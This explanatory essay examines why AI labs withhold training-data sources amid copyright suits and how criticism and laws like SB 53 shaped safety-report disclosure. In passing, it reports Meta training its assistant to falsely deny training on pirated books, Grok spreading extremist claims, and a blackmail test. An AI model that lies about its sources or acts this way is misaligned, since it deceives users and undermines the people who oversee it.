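Meta released Llama 2 eleven days after book authors sued the company. In the accompanying paper, its researchers described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources, without data from Meta's products or services. They named no book collection for Llama 2, or for Llama 3 the next year.

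*Plaintiffs' Reply to Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (Kadrey et al., 2025) cites testimony that withholding the datasets for Llama 2 and Llama 3 was "a decision by our legal department". Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, had "no input".

They also quote an internal document about Library Genesis (LibGen), a pirate library that Meta used after Books3. It contains the sentence "in no case would we disclose publicly that we had trained on libgen" and a warning that media coverage of Meta's use of a dataset it knew to be pirated "may undermine our negotiating position with regulators". Bloomberg Law's *Zuckerberg Approved AI Training on Pirated Books, Filings Say* (January 2025) reported the authors' allegation that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had approved the use of a pirated book dataset.

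The secrecy went beyond papers. After The Atlantic described the origins of Books3 in 2023, Meta employees discussed whether the public could "deduce" that the company had also used Books3 for Llama 2. According to a brief from the authors suing Meta, the company trained its models to tell users that they had not been trained on pirated material. Hugo Touvron, a LLaMA researcher, acknowledged in testimony that Meta's assistant had learned to give a false answer when users asked whether it had trained on LibGen.

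Meta also removed titles, authors' names and copyright notices from the pirated books. It says this repetitive text would have lowered the quality of the data. The plaintiffs reply that Meta must have been hiding something, because it left about 12,000 copyright notices in the Gutenberg books it processed at the same time. Meta's witnesses also said the removal was meant to stop the models from repeating the notices to users. That motive is less damning than concealment but still a legal concern.

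Meta staff later considered putting the source information back, partly because it might let a model cite its sources, but they worried that users would extract the list. The engineer Melanie Kambadur wrote that "we have to be basically 100% confident no one can extract this data", and she did not think they could be that confident. Staff tried replacing titles and authors' names with codes, but feared that someone might decode them. If the brief describes this accurately, legal risk limited both what Meta published and the information its models could give users about their sources.

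### Was it the lawsuit?

This evidence is unusually good because it includes sworn testimony about who made the decision, but the authors' lawyers chose which exhibits to quote. The testimony attributes the decision to the legal department but doesn't include the department's advice, which privilege would normally protect. The document about LibGen lists regulators and the press as reasons for caution, so copyright suits were only part of the concern.

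The dates also make it unlikely that the Kadrey suit caused Meta's silence, since Meta would have had only eleven days to rewrite a long paper and get it approved again. But Meta had reason to expect a suit before July. Programmers had sued OpenAI, Microsoft and GitHub over an AI coding tool in November 2022, and artists had sued the makers of image generators the following January. According to the authors' lawyers, Meta had paused its efforts to license books in April 2023, so it was already deciding how to obtain them. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, a summary of the case, adds that Meta gave up on licences after finding them harder to get than it had expected.

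Competition doesn't explain well why Meta withheld the list of data sources for Llama 2, because Meta disclosed other details that rivals could use. The Llama 2 paper reports about 3.3 million hours of processor time for the main training, estimates the carbon emissions, and describes the training methods at length. Meta also let people download the finished models. The list it withheld was what a plaintiff most needed. By contrast, OpenAI had withheld both the computing power and the data used for GPT-4 four months earlier.

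Legal risk explains the difference between the two papers better than competition does, and without it Meta would probably have published a table like the one for LLaMA. Competition may have played some part, since a rival could have learned something from Meta's data mix.

The lawsuit later forced Meta to disclose some of what it had withheld because of the risk of suits. According to the court's *Discovery Order*, Meta admitted that a dataset for each of Llama 1, 2 and 3 included text from one or more published books. This admission was much vaguer than what Meta's researchers had volunteered about LLaMA, and it revealed far less than the internal messages did.

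### OpenAI's renamed books

OpenAI was vague about its training books long before any author sued. In the May 2020 paper on GPT-3, the company's researchers listed two collections, Books1 and Books2. They gave the size of each, 67 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in total, and its share of the training mix, but did not say where the books came from.

The two collections came from LibGen, and OpenAI does not dispute this. The authors suing OpenAI allege in the Authors Guild's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2026) that staff had called the collections "Libgen1" and "Libgen 2", and that OpenAI changed the names for the paper to conceal piracy. OpenAI wrote in its *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) that it trained GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, but no other model in the suit, on book compilations from LibGen.

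If the allegation about the names is right, OpenAI hid the source more than three years before the first authors sued, so the renaming can't be a response to the current litigation. The company may have feared a suit, bad publicity or both.

When Paul Tremblay and another novelist sued OpenAI in June 2023, their lawyers used the dataset sizes in the GPT-3 paper to estimate that Books2 held about 294,000 titles, and argued that only pirate libraries offered that many books. A cautious lawyer could reasonably have concluded that publishing even the size of a dataset was unsafe.

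OpenAI deleted both collections in mid-2022. Stein (2026), the federal judge hearing the case in New York, recounts in *Opinion & Order* how OpenAI's explanation has changed several times.

- In March 2024 OpenAI's lawyers wrote to the authors that it had deleted the collections "due to their non-use".
- In January 2025 an OpenAI lawyer testified that the decision had involved legal counsel. OpenAI's attorneys then told the witness not to answer further questions about it.
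- In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew the earlier letter, along with a court filing that gave the same reason, and replaced both with versions that left it out.
- In July 2025 it told the authors it did not believe there were any reasons for the deletion that weren't privileged.

On October 1, 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to produce most of the internal messages the authors and news publishers had requested, finding that they did not qualify as legal advice. The messages covered OpenAI's training process, the deletion of LibGen material and plans to collect more books, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Slack Messages About IP Risks, Data Deletion* (2025). Wang did not decide whether OpenAI also had to hand over what it had written to its lawyers about the deletion.

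Wang ruled on November 24 that OpenAI had waived privilege by giving a reason and then retracting it, and by denying that it had wilfully broken the law, which amounted to a claim of good faith. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang rules v. OpenAI again, holding waived attorney-client privilege* (2025), a law blog post, described the result as "Damned if you do, damned if you don't," because another judge had faulted Anthropic for keeping pirated books in a permanent library, while Wang suggested that deleting them could be evidence of wilful infringement.

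In February 2026, Stein reversed the finding that OpenAI had waived privilege. He reasoned that the words "due to non-use" revealed no legal advice, and that a company doesn't claim good faith just by denying an accusation. Privilege doesn't protect messages meant to further or hide a crime, but Stein agreed with Wang that the authors had not shown that these messages were meant to do so.

To keep the messages private, OpenAI told the court it would not argue that it had believed its conduct was lawful. If a court accepts that defence, it can cut damages to $200 a work, compared with up to $150,000 for wilful infringement.

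The public now knows where Books1 and Books2 came from, mainly because authors sued. It still doesn't know why OpenAI deleted them, since any legal reasons remain in privileged messages. OpenAI recovered versions of both collections and gave them to the authors, who say the recovered versions are incomplete. The authors' public filing also redacts the number of books OpenAI took from LibGen and the name of another source.

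### Silence before the suits

Google followed a similar course to OpenAI and Meta. In an April 2022 paper on the PaLM model, Google researchers listed the sources of training data and the share of each, including 13% for books. For PaLM 2, in May 2023, they listed only broad categories such as web documents, books and code. An author was among those who sued Google in July 2023.

| Lab | More detailed account | Later, vaguer account | First suit by authors |
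|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3, May 2020 | GPT-4, March 2023 | June 2023 |
| Google | PaLM, April 2022 | PaLM 2, May 2023 | July 2023 |
| Meta | LLaMA, February 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 | July 2023 |

OpenAI and Google cut back on what they disclosed about their training data before authors sued them. Meta did so after it was sued, but so soon afterwards that the suit probably wasn't the cause. Suits against other companies could have influenced all three, as could the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, which turned language models from research projects into products and gave every lab more to protect from rivals. These events happened within months of each other, so the table can't separate their effects.

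Later events support the legal explanation more strongly. In March 2024 authors sued Nvidia and Databricks. Nvidia's public model descriptions named the Pile, a dataset that included Books3, and Databricks' subsidiary MosaicML had listed a copy of Books3 among its training data. These disclosures gave the plaintiffs the main fact they needed. Any lab still deciding how much to publish could see that companies had been sued after naming their sources.

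Some people who build datasets say that copyright lawsuits have made AI labs less open about their training data. In June 2025 the nonprofit EleutherAI released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. Its executive director, Stella Biderman, wrote that copyright suits had not meaningfully changed where companies got their data but had drastically reduced their transparency. She added that researchers at some companies had told EleutherAI that lawsuits were the reason they could not release work that deals closely with data.

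Biderman is well placed to know, since EleutherAI works with researchers at many companies. She also has a stake in the issue, because EleutherAI compiled the original Pile, which included Books3, and was releasing the Common Pile to show that openly licensed text could be enough to train a good model. Her account doesn't name the companies or researchers, so outsiders can't check how many there were. But it matches Meta's internal documents, and it concerns research on data in general, so the labs she describes are withholding more than lists of books.

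The lawsuits probably made the practice of not naming training data permanent and spread it to researchers who would otherwise have published, but they probably did not start it.

### Can a law make labs name their data?

California tried to counter developers' incentive to withhold details of their training data with AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026. The law requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to post a summary of their training data. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the twelve topics the summary must cover, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, when the developer collected them, whether it bought or licensed them, and whether they contain copyrighted works or personal information.

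Those questions would be very useful if labs answered them precisely. A truthful answer about sources for GPT-3 should have included LibGen. But the law requires only a "high-level summary", which the developer writes. A lab can disclose that its data includes copyrighted works, which almost everyone assumes, without naming one. *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026) considers an illustrator who wants to know whether xAI's Grok trained on a particular drawing. The summary may say where a dataset came from and when it was collected, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

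Developers use a European Commission template for the training data summary that the EU AI Act requires. They must name large public datasets, describe other kinds of data in general terms and list the domains that supplied the most scraped text, generally the top 10% by volume. A newspaper could find its website on that list, but a novelist would have more trouble finding out whether a book was used because the template doesn't require individual titles.

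OpenAI and Anthropic both posted AB 2013 disclosures without going to court, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. Posting them counts as compliance, but it doesn't show that either company revealed anything it had previously withheld. A summary can address all twelve required topics without telling an author which books a model was trained on.

A lab with pirated training data has much to lose by disclosing it, so the penalty for not disclosing matters. AB 2013 has no enforcement provision of its own. According to Mondaq, the state attorney general would have to use California's general law against unfair business practices, which limits civil penalties to $2,500 per violation. A court would have to count 600,000 violations to match Anthropic's $1.5 billion book settlement. No court has decided whether a missing disclosure page counts as one violation or as one for each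 affected Californian.

The EU's penalties are larger. The Commission can fine the developer of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is more. A company with $50 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to $1.5 billion. This may help explain why European summaries of training data became more common once fines were possible. Even a $1.5 billion fine would only match the damages from one big copyright case. A lab that expected to be caught would weigh the fine against the damages, and it might avoid both by publishing a vague summary.

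### xAI's challenge to AB 2013

Elon Musk's company xAI sued California on December 29, 2025, three days before the deadline for the first summaries. xAI asked the court to stop the attorney general from enforcing the law while the case continued. It argued that the law would force it to give up trade secrets without compensation and would violate the First Amendment by compelling it to speak.

In March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's training data disclosure law while xAI's lawsuit against it continues. He accepted that datasets could be trade secrets, but said xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals about the AI model development industry" and had not shown that its own data differed from its competitors' in a way worth protecting. On free speech, he compared the law to other rules that make companies give customers facts about what they are buying. He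 found nothing in the law's text to support xAI's claim that California wanted to influence its models' views by exposing their data. Bernal decided only that xAI is unlikely to win, and the full case is undecided.

xAI appealed, filing its opening brief in May, according to CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026), a page by a policy group. The Knight First Amendment Institute, which usually defends free speech against government, took California's side. In the Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026), it argues that big technology companies control what the public can learn about AI systems and that transparency laws can loosen that control. The appeals court heard the case on November 18, 2026 and had not published a decision by November 28.

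xAI also argued in the lower court that consumers don't care about training data, according to Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*. They support the law and compare its summaries to ingredient labels on food. If xAI is right, the labs' silence is unsurprising, since unravelling needs buyers who notice what is missing. The people who do care are mostly copyright owners, researchers and journalists, and labs have little commercial reason to satisfy them.

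xAI's trade-secret claim fits the view that competition drives secrecy, but a company facing copyright suits would also have reason to make it, because the risk of rivals copying its methods is a better argument in court than the risk of authors suing. OpenAI and Anthropic posted summaries of their training data, which suggests that a lab can satisfy the law, at least by its own reading, without revealing anything important to rivals. If the appeals court sides with xAI, the ruling would block enforcement only against xAI for now, but other developers would have a strong reason to bring the same claim.

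### What the settlement and the rulings change

In June 2025 two federal judges in California ruled on training with books. In Bartz v. Anthropic, Judge William Alsup found that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, as was scanning printed books that Anthropic had bought. But he refused to excuse Anthropic's downloading of millions of books from LibGen and another pirate library to keep in a permanent collection. The National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) reports that the court gave final approval to the resulting $1.5 billion settlement on July 20, 2026. The settlement covers about 482,000 works at roughly $3,000 each, before fees.

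In Kadrey, Judge Vince Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Meta on fair use, but largely because the authors suing the company had not produced the right evidence. He wrote in the *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* that training on copyrighted works would often "dramatically undermine the market for those works". The authors are still pursuing a claim that Meta uploaded copyrighted books to other people while downloading them.

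The rulings made it less risky than in 2023 for a lab to say that it bought or licensed its books, and gave labs that used pirate libraries a clearer idea of what an admission could cost. By the unravelling argument, labs with clean data should now advertise it. There is little sign of this so far, perhaps because few labs have clean data for every model they still sell, and because buying the books wouldn't settle the question of market harm that Chhabria raised.

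The settlement lets authors check whether their book is on a court-approved list of works that Anthropic downloaded, though it did not necessarily train a model on them. But it also ended the case before a trial that might have made many more documents public. The settlement leaves Anthropic open to claims over works missing from the list, its future conduct and what its models write, so Anthropic still has legal reasons to say little about its data.

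Appeals courts have not settled the main question. In September 2026 the Third Circuit ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used a competitor's summaries of court cases to train a legal search tool, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI, according to the Rio Times' *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026).

*Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein has been asked to rule on OpenAI's case without a trial and that on November 6 he allowed outside groups to file 56 briefs. His ruling will probably be the next big decision. The authors suing OpenAI want him to treat downloading books from LibGen as a violation in its own right, while OpenAI argues that downloading and training were parts of a single fair use. If OpenAI wins on that point, labs will have much less to fear from naming a pirated source, and continued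 silence would suggest that competition or reputation matters more than legal risk. If the authors win, every lab that has used a pirate library will have a stronger reason to keep it out of its papers and its AB 2013 summary.

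## Public criticism and missing safety reports

A lab can protect itself from copyright claims by saying less about its data, but it can end complaints about a missing system card by publishing the card. Labs have published several cards after such complaints, though most of these labs had probably planned to publish something eventually. The criticism may have produced reports that would otherwise never have appeared, or it may only have sped up their release.

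### What the labs had promised

Critics usually start with what the labs have promised to publish. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to report publicly on their models' abilities, limits and safety tests. Nine more companies signed later. In May 2024 Google, OpenAI, xAI and 13 others signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul, agreeing, among other things, to explain what part governments and other outsiders play in assessing their models' risks. Neither set of commitments carries a penalty for companies that break it.

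In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies that signed the White House commitments. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company reports its safety evaluations, and answered them using only what the companies had published by December 31, 2024. Two researchers, working separately, scored every company. They agreed on 363 of the 480 answers, and the whole team settled the rest.

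The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80%, and Apple scored lowest, at 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which helps to sell them, but only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI reported safety evaluations.

The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it doesn't show that the commitments changed anything. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69% and the eight that signed in September 2023 averaged 45%, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' practices already matched the commitments more closely.

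A zero also means only that the researchers found no public proof. Most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything, so a company that protects its model weights well but publishes nothing about it would score zero for security. The paper gives two averages for the commitment on securing model weights, 17% and 22.9%, apparently because it gives Palantir no points in one place and full marks in another.

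The scores also went out of date quickly. Google earned 86% for public reporting, but less than three months after the cut-off date it released its best model without a system card.

### Six late or missing cards

The table counts days from when outsiders could first use each model.

| Model | Released | First safety report | Gap in days | Critics | Lab's stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
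| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | March 25, 2025 | April 16, 2025 | 22 | Reporters and policy experts, then 60 UK legislators | The release was "experimental" |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | April 14, 2025 | None | – | Reporters | It was "not a frontier model" |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 9, 2025 | August 20, 2025 | 42 | Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic | None given |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think (Google) | February 12, 2026 | Later that month | 16 at most | Policy advocates | Google's safety framework did not require one |
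| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | February 17, 2026 (beta) | April 7, 2026 | 49 | Few, if any | None known |
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI, formerly xAI) | July 8, 2026 | July 14, 2026 | 6 | The Midas Project | None known |

These cases attracted attention or are easy to check against a dated document, so they are weak evidence of how often labs publish late. They are more useful for comparing what happened after each complaint.

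### Google's early card and its later lapse

According to *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by the campaign group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on April 3, 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no model card because the company considered the release experimental. Google planned to publish the card when the finished version launched. Six days later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) wrote in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google appeared to have broken its promises to the US government and at international summits. The card came out a week after that, while Google was still calling the model a preview.

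Google had already said it would publish the card. If that plan was real, criticism probably only sped up publication by weeks or months.

*Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (Kahn and Nolan, 2025) describes a six-page model card that lacked key results, such as those from red-teaming, in which testers try to trick a model into giving dangerous answers. Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank in Washington, called the card "meager". He thought that Google either hadn't finished its safety tests or had decided to hold back the results until every Google user had the model. The card also didn't mention outside testers until April 28, when Google added a reference to "third party external testers" without naming them. A longer technical report appeared in late June, as Google had said it would once the final version was ready.

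In August 2025, 60 British legislators signed an open letter organised by PauseAI. They asked Google to count a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the government agencies and other outsiders that had tested each model. Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, reported that Google stood by its existing process. But its spokesperson also said that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, had tested Gemini 2.5, which Google had declined to confirm or deny when Fortune asked in April. The legislators therefore learned one new fact, nearly five months late, from a press statement instead of a model card.

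Google was prompt with the model card for its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro. *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout* (Goldman, 2025) reports that the card leaked early on the morning of the launch in November 2025, so Google must have had it ready. The criticism may have changed Google's habits, but the EU rules for general-purpose models, which had taken effect that August, could explain the change just as well.

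The improvement didn't cover every release. When Google decided to publish only one full safety report per model family, Bankston warned that versions adapted from a main model might go without one. In February 2026 Google released an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think, a mode that uses more computing power on hard problems, with no safety results. The previous generation had its own model card, dated August 1, 2025 (Google's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025)).

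Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, asked publicly where the new card was. He complained that companies that disclose risks face scrutiny, as Anthropic did over its blackmail test, while companies that publish nothing avoid it. Google answered that its safety framework did not require an assessment, but that it had run extra tests and would share them. Later that month it released a related model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, along with Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026). In the accompanying safety documents, Google stated briefly that Deep Think looked no more dangerous than the ordinary model, allowing for its higher running costs. Google did not publish the test results, so readers could not check this conclusion.

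### Why GPT-4.1 never got a card

OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 needed no safety report because the company's reasoning models, such as o3 and o4-mini, did better on many standard tests. The White House commitments gave this argument some support. The July 2023 version covered only models more powerful than any then available in the industry, and the September version covered models more powerful than a company's own best model, so OpenAI could argue that neither version covered GPT-4.1.

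Kahn and Nolan objected that OpenAI was advertising GPT-4.1 as more capable than GPT-4o, whose safety tests had found risks that OpenAI judged low enough for release. Nobody outside OpenAI could tell whether the newer model's risks were also that low. This is a good objection, because a model can be more dangerous than its predecessor without being the best on the market. But it didn't persuade OpenAI, and GPT-4.1 still had no safety report at the end of August.

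The work of writing a card probably does not explain why OpenAI refused to publish one for GPT-4.1, since it published one for o3 and o4-mini two days after releasing that model. According to the newsletter Transformer, OpenAI also initially released Deep Research, a tool that searches the web and writes reports, without a card, although it gave the newsletter's writer some information about its tests of the tool.

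### xAI's first card

Grok 4's model card is the one least likely to have been published without criticism. xAI had released earlier versions of Grok without publishing safety tests, even after signing the Seoul commitments. When it did the same with Grok 4 in July 2025, researchers at competing labs objected. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese developer DeepSeek normally publish model cards, according to Futurism's *Ring The Alarm*. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the omission "reckless". Storyboard18's *OpenAI and Anthropic warn* reported that Barak wrote he had hesitated to post because he worked for a competitor, but that "it's not about competition".

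xAI did not answer when Fortune asked whether a card existed, according to Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety and advises xAI, replied to the critics that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. He gave no results. His reply may have made silence harder for xAI to keep up, because outsiders now knew that results existed.

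xAI's card for Grok 4 came 42 days after the launch. In it the company reported tests of whether the model helps with harmful requests, whether it deceives people, and how much it knows about dangerous biology, chemistry and hacking.

Besides criticism from rival researchers, xAI faced other pressure that summer. The day before the launch, an earlier version of Grok praised Hitler on X, and the company apologised a few days later. xAI was also late with its safety policy. It published an eight-page draft in February 2025 but missed its own deadline for the final version, which the Midas Project noticed and *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA* (Wiggers, 2025) reported. The final policy and the card both came out in August, the month EU duties for general-purpose models began. xAI had signed part of the EU's code, and its staff may have written both documents mainly for European regulators.

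Publishing its safety policy and test results exposed xAI to more criticism. The new policy required models to be dishonest in fewer than half of the cases on a standard honesty test, with no exception for coding tools. Later in August xAI released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that broke the policy, according to Drew's *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. AI Lab Watch, a watchdog, could point this out because it could compare the published results with the policy.

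The criticism of Grok 4 does not seem to have taught xAI to publish system cards promptly. The following year, xAI released the card for Grok 4.20 49 days after the model's first public beta. The *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) covers malicious use, loss of control, weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The delay seems to have drawn little public criticism before xAI published the card. xAI may have timed the card to the end of the beta, as Google had meant to do with Gemini 2.5 Pro.

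Grok 4.5 also launched without a card, and Handy AI's newsletter *Model Drop* noted its absence the next day. Center for AI Safety's *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* reported the Midas Project's argument that the company, by then called SpaceXAI, may have broken California's SB 53, which requires a transparency report with a new model. The card appeared six days after launch, much sooner than those for Grok 4 and Grok 4.20. But critics now had a law to cite, so the speed can't be credited to criticism alone.

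SpaceXAI wrote in its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) that the card's main purpose was to detail the model's capabilities. The card reads partly as advertising and opens with pages of scores for coding and office work, but it later discloses safety results. With its usual safeguards off, Grok 4.5 scored 80.4% on a test of reproducing known software flaws, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 73.7%. When testers used tricks to get around the safeguards, the model complied with 0.73% of requests it should have refused. SpaceXAI described the model's knowledge of hazardous biology and chemistry as below the threshold for concern.

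### System prompts and exit agreements

Critics have also changed what labs publish besides system cards. On May 14, 2025, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies to unrelated posts on X. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user types anything. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub and did so almost immediately.

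The speed of the disclosure and xAI's stated reason for it make this a fairly clear case of criticism causing disclosure. xAI also gave up little by publishing its chatbot's instructions, because users can often get a chatbot to reveal them anyway.

The published prompts soon proved useful but incomplete. In July, after Grok's posts about Hitler, the software developer Simon Willison quoted a published line telling Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Willison (2025) later added that xAI had blamed a different set of instructions. If xAI's account is right, anyone who relied on the published line would have blamed the wrong text. In late August, xAI seems to have added instructions against misuse, which it published only afterwards.

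The company had published the prompts to calm one scandal, and Virginia later used them in a lawsuit over another. The state sued several of Elon Musk's companies over sexualised images made with Grok, and its attorney general quoted the prompts in the complaint, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*. The prompts instructed Grok to "assume good intent" and stated that words such as "teenage" or "girl" did not necessarily mean that someone was underage. Lawyers at other labs will probably notice that published prompts can be used this way.

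On May 17, 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign exit agreements promising never to criticise the company. Anyone who refused risked losing vested equity, the shares they had already earned. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised the next day, saying that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that staff were already correcting the paperwork. Vox then published company documents, some signed by senior executives, that gave OpenAI the power to take back vested equity. On May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it was releasing them from the promise, except where the company had made the same promise in return.

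Altman's remark suggests that OpenAI might have changed the agreements without the scandal. But changing the form for future leavers is a smaller step than releasing people who had already signed, which OpenAI did only after six days of bad publicity. The reversal mattered for disclosure because much of what outsiders know about labs' decisions comes from former employees. Daniel Kokotajlo, who later described a chilling effect on OpenAI's research, had refused to sign.

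### When criticism works

A lab's earlier promise gives critics a standard to hold it to, but doesn't guarantee that the lab will comply. xAI signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024 and published no safety tests for Grok until August 2025. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026, and found published safety results for 31, only nine of which had results by launch day, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. None of the companies had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control dangers. One of the companies, Z.AI, had signed the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu. The review had no matching figures for American labs, and the Chinese companies may have run tests privately.

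Promises also help less when their wording lets a company avoid publishing. OpenAI said GPT-4.1 did not need a separate safety report because it was not a "frontier" model, and Google defended the missing report for Gemini 2.5 Pro by calling the release "experimental". The British legislators asked Google to define deployment for this reason. A promise to publish a report within, for example, ten days of any outsider gaining access would leave much less room for dispute.

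Specific requests have worked better than general ones. Google mentioned outside testers 12 days after publishing a model card that left them out, and it eventually confirmed the UK institute's role. Complaints that its cards lacked detail achieved much less. Readers can easily see whether a lab has named a tester, but a lab can always say that its report is detailed enough.

Rival researchers may be especially persuasive critics. They know what producing a safety card involves, and a lab cannot easily claim that publishing one is impractical when their employers do it. But Grok 4 is the only case here in which they led the criticism, and xAI was under several other pressures at the time. Rival labs have also had lapses, and Barak's employer had released GPT-4.1 without a card three months earlier.

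The record best fits the explanation that labs concede when doing so carries little burden or risk. They gave way quickly when critics wanted a short document, a set of prompts that users could often extract, or the removal of a clause that embarrassed the company. They resisted when critics wanted full test results, and they also resist admitting fault when a law is involved. Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 OpenAI rejected the Midas Project's claim that the company had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. Accepting that claim could have meant admitting a breach of SB 53.

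## Disclosure laws and what they have added

In the United States before 2026, a lab that broke a promise to publish a safety report usually risked only its reputation. Under California's SB 53, it can also face a fine. But the biggest labs already published safety frameworks and system cards, so the law could lead to more documents without giving the public new information. Comparing labs' mandatory disclosures with their earlier voluntary ones can show whether the public has learned more.

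### What SB 53 makes labs publish

SB 53 covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, including affiliates.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it sets danger thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside evaluators, protects its model weights and manages the risks of using its own models internally. It must follow the framework, review it every year and publish its reasons for any material change within 30 days. By the day it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must also publish a report, which can be a system card, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

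The law defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A lab can therefore comply without publishing anything about bias or its chatbot's effect on users' mental health. Training data falls under a separate California law, AB 2013.

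SB 53 closes some of the gaps that labs relied on in 2025. The duty to publish a report depends on computing power and on whether outsiders can use the model, so a lab can no longer skip the report by calling a release "experimental", as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro, or "not a frontier model", as OpenAI did with GPT-4.1.

The law still has two gaps. It exempts releases made mainly to develop or evaluate a model, and a lab might argue that this covers a public beta. xAI's Grok 4.20 beta, for instance, ran for seven weeks under the new law without a system card. Each developer also decides for itself when a model has changed enough to need a new report.

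Google released an upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think in February 2026 without safety results. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the Midas Project, that it scored 84.6% on a reasoning test on which Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied. Gallagher suspects that it was running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released a week later.

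### What goes only to the state

Some of the information that SB 53 requires never reaches the public. Labs report serious incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services, and large developers also send it summaries of the risks from their internal use of models, by default every three months. The public records law does not apply to these filings. From January 2027 the office will publish an annual report on incidents, but only with anonymised and combined information.

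Labs may also redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the full version for five years. These explanations could help readers, who usually can't tell whether a lab has left something out. They will help less if they are as general as the single sentence Anthropic gave for 27 of the transparency index's questions in 2025.

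The law also protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation to the attorney general, federal authorities or people in the company who can act on it. It does not protect them for telling a journalist.

Employees can sue over retaliation, but only the attorney general can seek the law's civil penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation. Gallagher reported in 2026 that Anthropic's revenue was approaching $20 billion a year, which is $1 million in under half an hour. The fine matters less than other consequences, such as bad publicity and a public finding that a plaintiff could cite.

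### New York, Illinois and the EU

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and large developers can already register, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The act resembles California's SB 53 but gives labs 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a critical incident. Fines for a first violation can reach $1 million. Like California, New York will require labs to submit regular summaries of risks from internal use of their models, and will keep those summaries confidential.

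Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The Illinois House passed it 110 to 0, and OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly supported it, according to the compliance blog Tech Jacks Solutions.

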